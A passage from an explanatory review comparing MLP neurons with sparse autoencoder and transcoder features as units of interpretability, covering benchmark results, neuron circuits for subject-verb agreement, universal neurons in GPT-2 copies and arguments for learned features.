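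| Units | Automatic interpretability | Probing | Variance explained | Uninterpretable, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 100% | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 16% | 32 |
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.85 | 70% | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 0.85 | 64% | 23 |
| Neurons in a random network | 0.68 | 0.80 | 100% | not rated |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer only a limited advantage. Neurons and SAE features do have similar scores, but SAE features also score close to neurons in a random, untrained network. On automatic interpretability, SAE features score only 0.10 higher than the random network, and ordinary neurons score 0.03 higher. In Llama-3.1-8B, the differences are 0.16 and 0.10. Ye and colleagues point out that differences between methods are usually much smaller than the variation they report around each score. By that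 standard, the benchmark would not separate SAE features from neurons in a random network either.

Keeping only the ten most active neurons raises the interpretability score almost to the SAE's, but those neurons explain only 16% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. The full set of neurons represents the layer completely but, on these figures, is less interpretable than the SAE.

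Neurons did better than SAE features on absorption, which measures whether a simple concept, such as words beginning with "S", ends up divided among several features. Neurons scored 0.000 and SAE features 0.087, where lower is better. The random network also scored low, at 0.007, so a low score does not require good features. SAE features did clearly better than neurons, 0.17 to 0.04, on a test of separating concepts that tend to occur together, such as a person's gender and profession. The test changes only 20 units at a time, which would put neurons at a disadvantage if a concept is spread over more than 20 of them. Ye and colleagues found this test unstable and treat it as supplementary.

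In the human rating, one author looked at the ten texts that most activated each unit, without knowing where the unit came from, and found 36 of 50 neurons and 35 of 50 SAE features uninterpretable. Since most units of both kinds were uninterpretable, the similar counts are as much evidence that the SAE features were weak as that the neurons were good. With 50 of each, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points, so SAE features could still be considerably better or worse than neurons.

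Transcoder features did better, with 23 out of 50 rated uninterpretable. They led neurons by 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points, so the difference is probably real. Much of it came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. The rater found 16 of these among the transcoder features and 6 among the neurons. For broader concepts, the counts were 11 and 8.

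This rating of SAE features is very different from the one by Bricken and colleagues, and several differences between the studies could explain why. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on the neurons' activations, with eight features for every neuron. Ye and colleagues used SAEs trained on the MLP layer's output vector, with fewer than two features for every neuron. Gemma-2-2B is also a much larger model, and a middle layer in it may represent ideas that are harder to recognise from ten passages. Each study relied on one author's judgement, and Ye's rater saw only top activating examples, which can make a mixed neuron look as if it has one meaning.

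Ye and colleagues also compared the output vectors of neurons with those of transcoder features. Only 527 neurons closely matched a feature, while 41% of neurons and 66% of features had no similar counterpart. The rater could interpret 23 of 50 matched features but only 9 of 50 neurons without a match, so neurons that match learned features tend to be easier to interpret.

The unmatched transcoder features may be features that the neurons mix together and the transcoder separated, or they may be artifacts of the transcoder that the layer doesn't use. Ye and colleagues could not tell which.

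### A circuit of 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in a different way. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". To test a set, they fixed every other unit at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

faithfulness = (m(set) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

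Here m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, and "none" means that every unit is set to its average. If "are" outscores the wrong form by 4 points in the full model, by 3.6 with the set alone, and by 0 with every unit at its average, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, setting only the units in the set to their averages. If the set contains everything that matters, the correct form's lead should disappear.

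Earlier studies had found that this kind of circuit needed far fewer SAE features than neurons. Arora and colleagues eliminated the difference with two changes. One was to measure neurons before the output projection, the matrix W_out that turns the MLP's hidden vector into its output. Earlier work had treated the coordinates of the output vector as neurons, although these do not form a privileged basis. Using actual MLP neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, so part of the reported advantage of SAEs had come from comparing them with output coordinates instead of neurons.

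The other change was a better attribution method, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the preference. The usual method, integrated gradients, is slow, and its estimates are noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which needs only one backward pass through the model. It replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the given text.

The Swish function, for example, multiplies its input by a sigmoid. If the input is 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope there is 1.09, so multiplying the slope by the input would attribute 2.18 to the input, more than the entire output. RelP treats the sigmoid as a constant 0.88, which gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, the correct total. These approximations affect only the ranking of the neurons, and Arora and colleagues tested the circuits in the original model.

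With both changes, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons gave almost perfect results, and SAE circuits were no longer smaller than neuron circuits. The SAEs in this comparison described the MLP output, the attention output or the residual stream, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained theirs directly on the neurons' activations.

### Does a small circuit mean clear neurons?

A small set of neurons can control a behaviour without being monosemantic. For example, a neuron might respond to both plural subjects and chemical formulas. Chemical formulas never appear in test sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", so the neuron works just as well in the circuit as one that responds only to plural subjects. Arora and colleagues show that relatively few neurons matter for subject-verb agreement, but their main experiments do not test what else those neurons do in ordinary text.

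The result counts against a simple view of superposition in which each relevant feature is spread over dozens of neurons, because a circuit of neurons should then be much larger than a circuit of features. But SAE features have problems that could enlarge their circuits, such as dividing one concept among several features. Equal size could therefore mean that the neurons are good units or that the SAE features are not.

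A second experiment gives some idea of what the neurons in a circuit respond to. Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of Llama to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, strengthening, weakening or reversing the activations changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

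Changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state in most of a set of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have an important and understandable role.

However, the group names don't describe everything the neurons respond to. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". Both may still contribute to the answer about Dallas. The 23 neurons are also the ones whose descriptions made the most sense, so we can't infer from them how readable the other 234 are.

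Neurons have practical advantages over dictionary features. Studying them doesn't require training another network, and they reproduce the layer's computation without error. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing every new dictionary-learning method with MLP neurons. They accept that circuits of this size are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Neurons that recur in different models

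If neurons were natural units, we might expect separately trained copies of a model to develop similar ones. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran each copy on the same 100 million tokens and looked for pairs of neurons in different copies that were active on the same tokens. As a baseline, they used random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. They called a neuron universal if its best correlations with neurons in the other copies exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

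Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium passed, or just over 1%. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model and about 4% in GPT-2 Small. The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many neurons have clear, recurring roles. A neuron could also be easy to interpret without having a counterpart in every copy.

The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Many responded to a particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. Others tracked the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as places in Japan. The universal neurons were inactive most of the time, with occasional large activations, as expected of neurons that detect something specific. The inputs to other neurons followed a bell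 curve, as they would if many small, unrelated influences were added together.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons whose role is clear from their output but not from the text that activates them. Some late neurons make a group of related tokens, such as years, more likely, and others make such a group less likely. One neuron in the last layer barely changes the relative scores of the tokens directly, but it adds a very long vector to the residual stream. The final LayerNorm then shrinks everything else, which makes the model less certain. For example, halving scores of 4 and 2 for two possible tokens changes their probabilities from 88% and 12% to 73% and 27%.

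The experiment also makes it unlikely that most mixed neurons represent a single feature that people fail to recognise. Such features should often have appeared as similar neurons in the other copies, but they rarely did. The result does not distinguish superposition from accidental overlap, because both allow different copies to combine features in different ways.

Even some universal neurons may have more than one meaning. GPT-2 Medium had many near-duplicate neurons, including 105 that respond to the start of a text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that these neurons share a common feature but also respond to different rare ones. They conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does.

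Bricken and colleagues made a similar comparison between two copies of their one-layer transformer. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other copy was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The features had an advantage, since each had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512. Still, the result suggests that the copies had learned much the same features and distributed them differently over their neurons.

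### The case for keeping learned features

Some evidence in favor of learned features comes from a much larger model than those in the critical studies. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, compared neurons with features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand. The neurons were much less interpretable and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. In a comparison of 100 of each, the features were again significantly more interpretable. In an automated test, the features' activations were also more specific than those of neurons in the preceding layer.

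This model was one of the most capable of its time, so the advantage of features is not limited to tiny transformers. But the study appeared before those that criticise learned features, and it does not answer their main objections. It compared how easy the units were to interpret, not how well they explained a particular behaviour, so its results are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues.

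The critical studies also contain some support for learned features. In Ye and colleagues' rating, transcoder features were more interpretable than neurons, which suggests that the poor result for SAE features may be due to the type of dictionary or the vector it was trained on. Arora and colleagues chose a behaviour before tracing its circuit, but an SAE needs no such starting point, so it can reveal features that nobody was looking for. For example, Bricken and colleagues were surprised to find separate features for different kinds of base64 text, including one for strings that encode readable text.

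Critics reply that such features are of limited value if simpler methods work as well. Gerstner and Schütze cite several studies in which SAEs did not always outperform simpler methods. They also describe a middle position, based on Gurnee and colleagues' earlier work on sparse probing, in which a feature is a combination of a few neurons or sometimes a single neuron. Nanda found that 92% of features were spread over many neurons, which suggests that this approach would miss most of what an SAE finds, at least in a one-layer model.

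SAEs are still widely used. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool and reported new work on them. In November, Barez and colleagues presented them as a principled way to break activations into interpretable features.

At least one leading group has moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, the larger aim that both neurons and learned features were meant to serve. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind was turning to work that it could test on current models and connect to specific safety goals.
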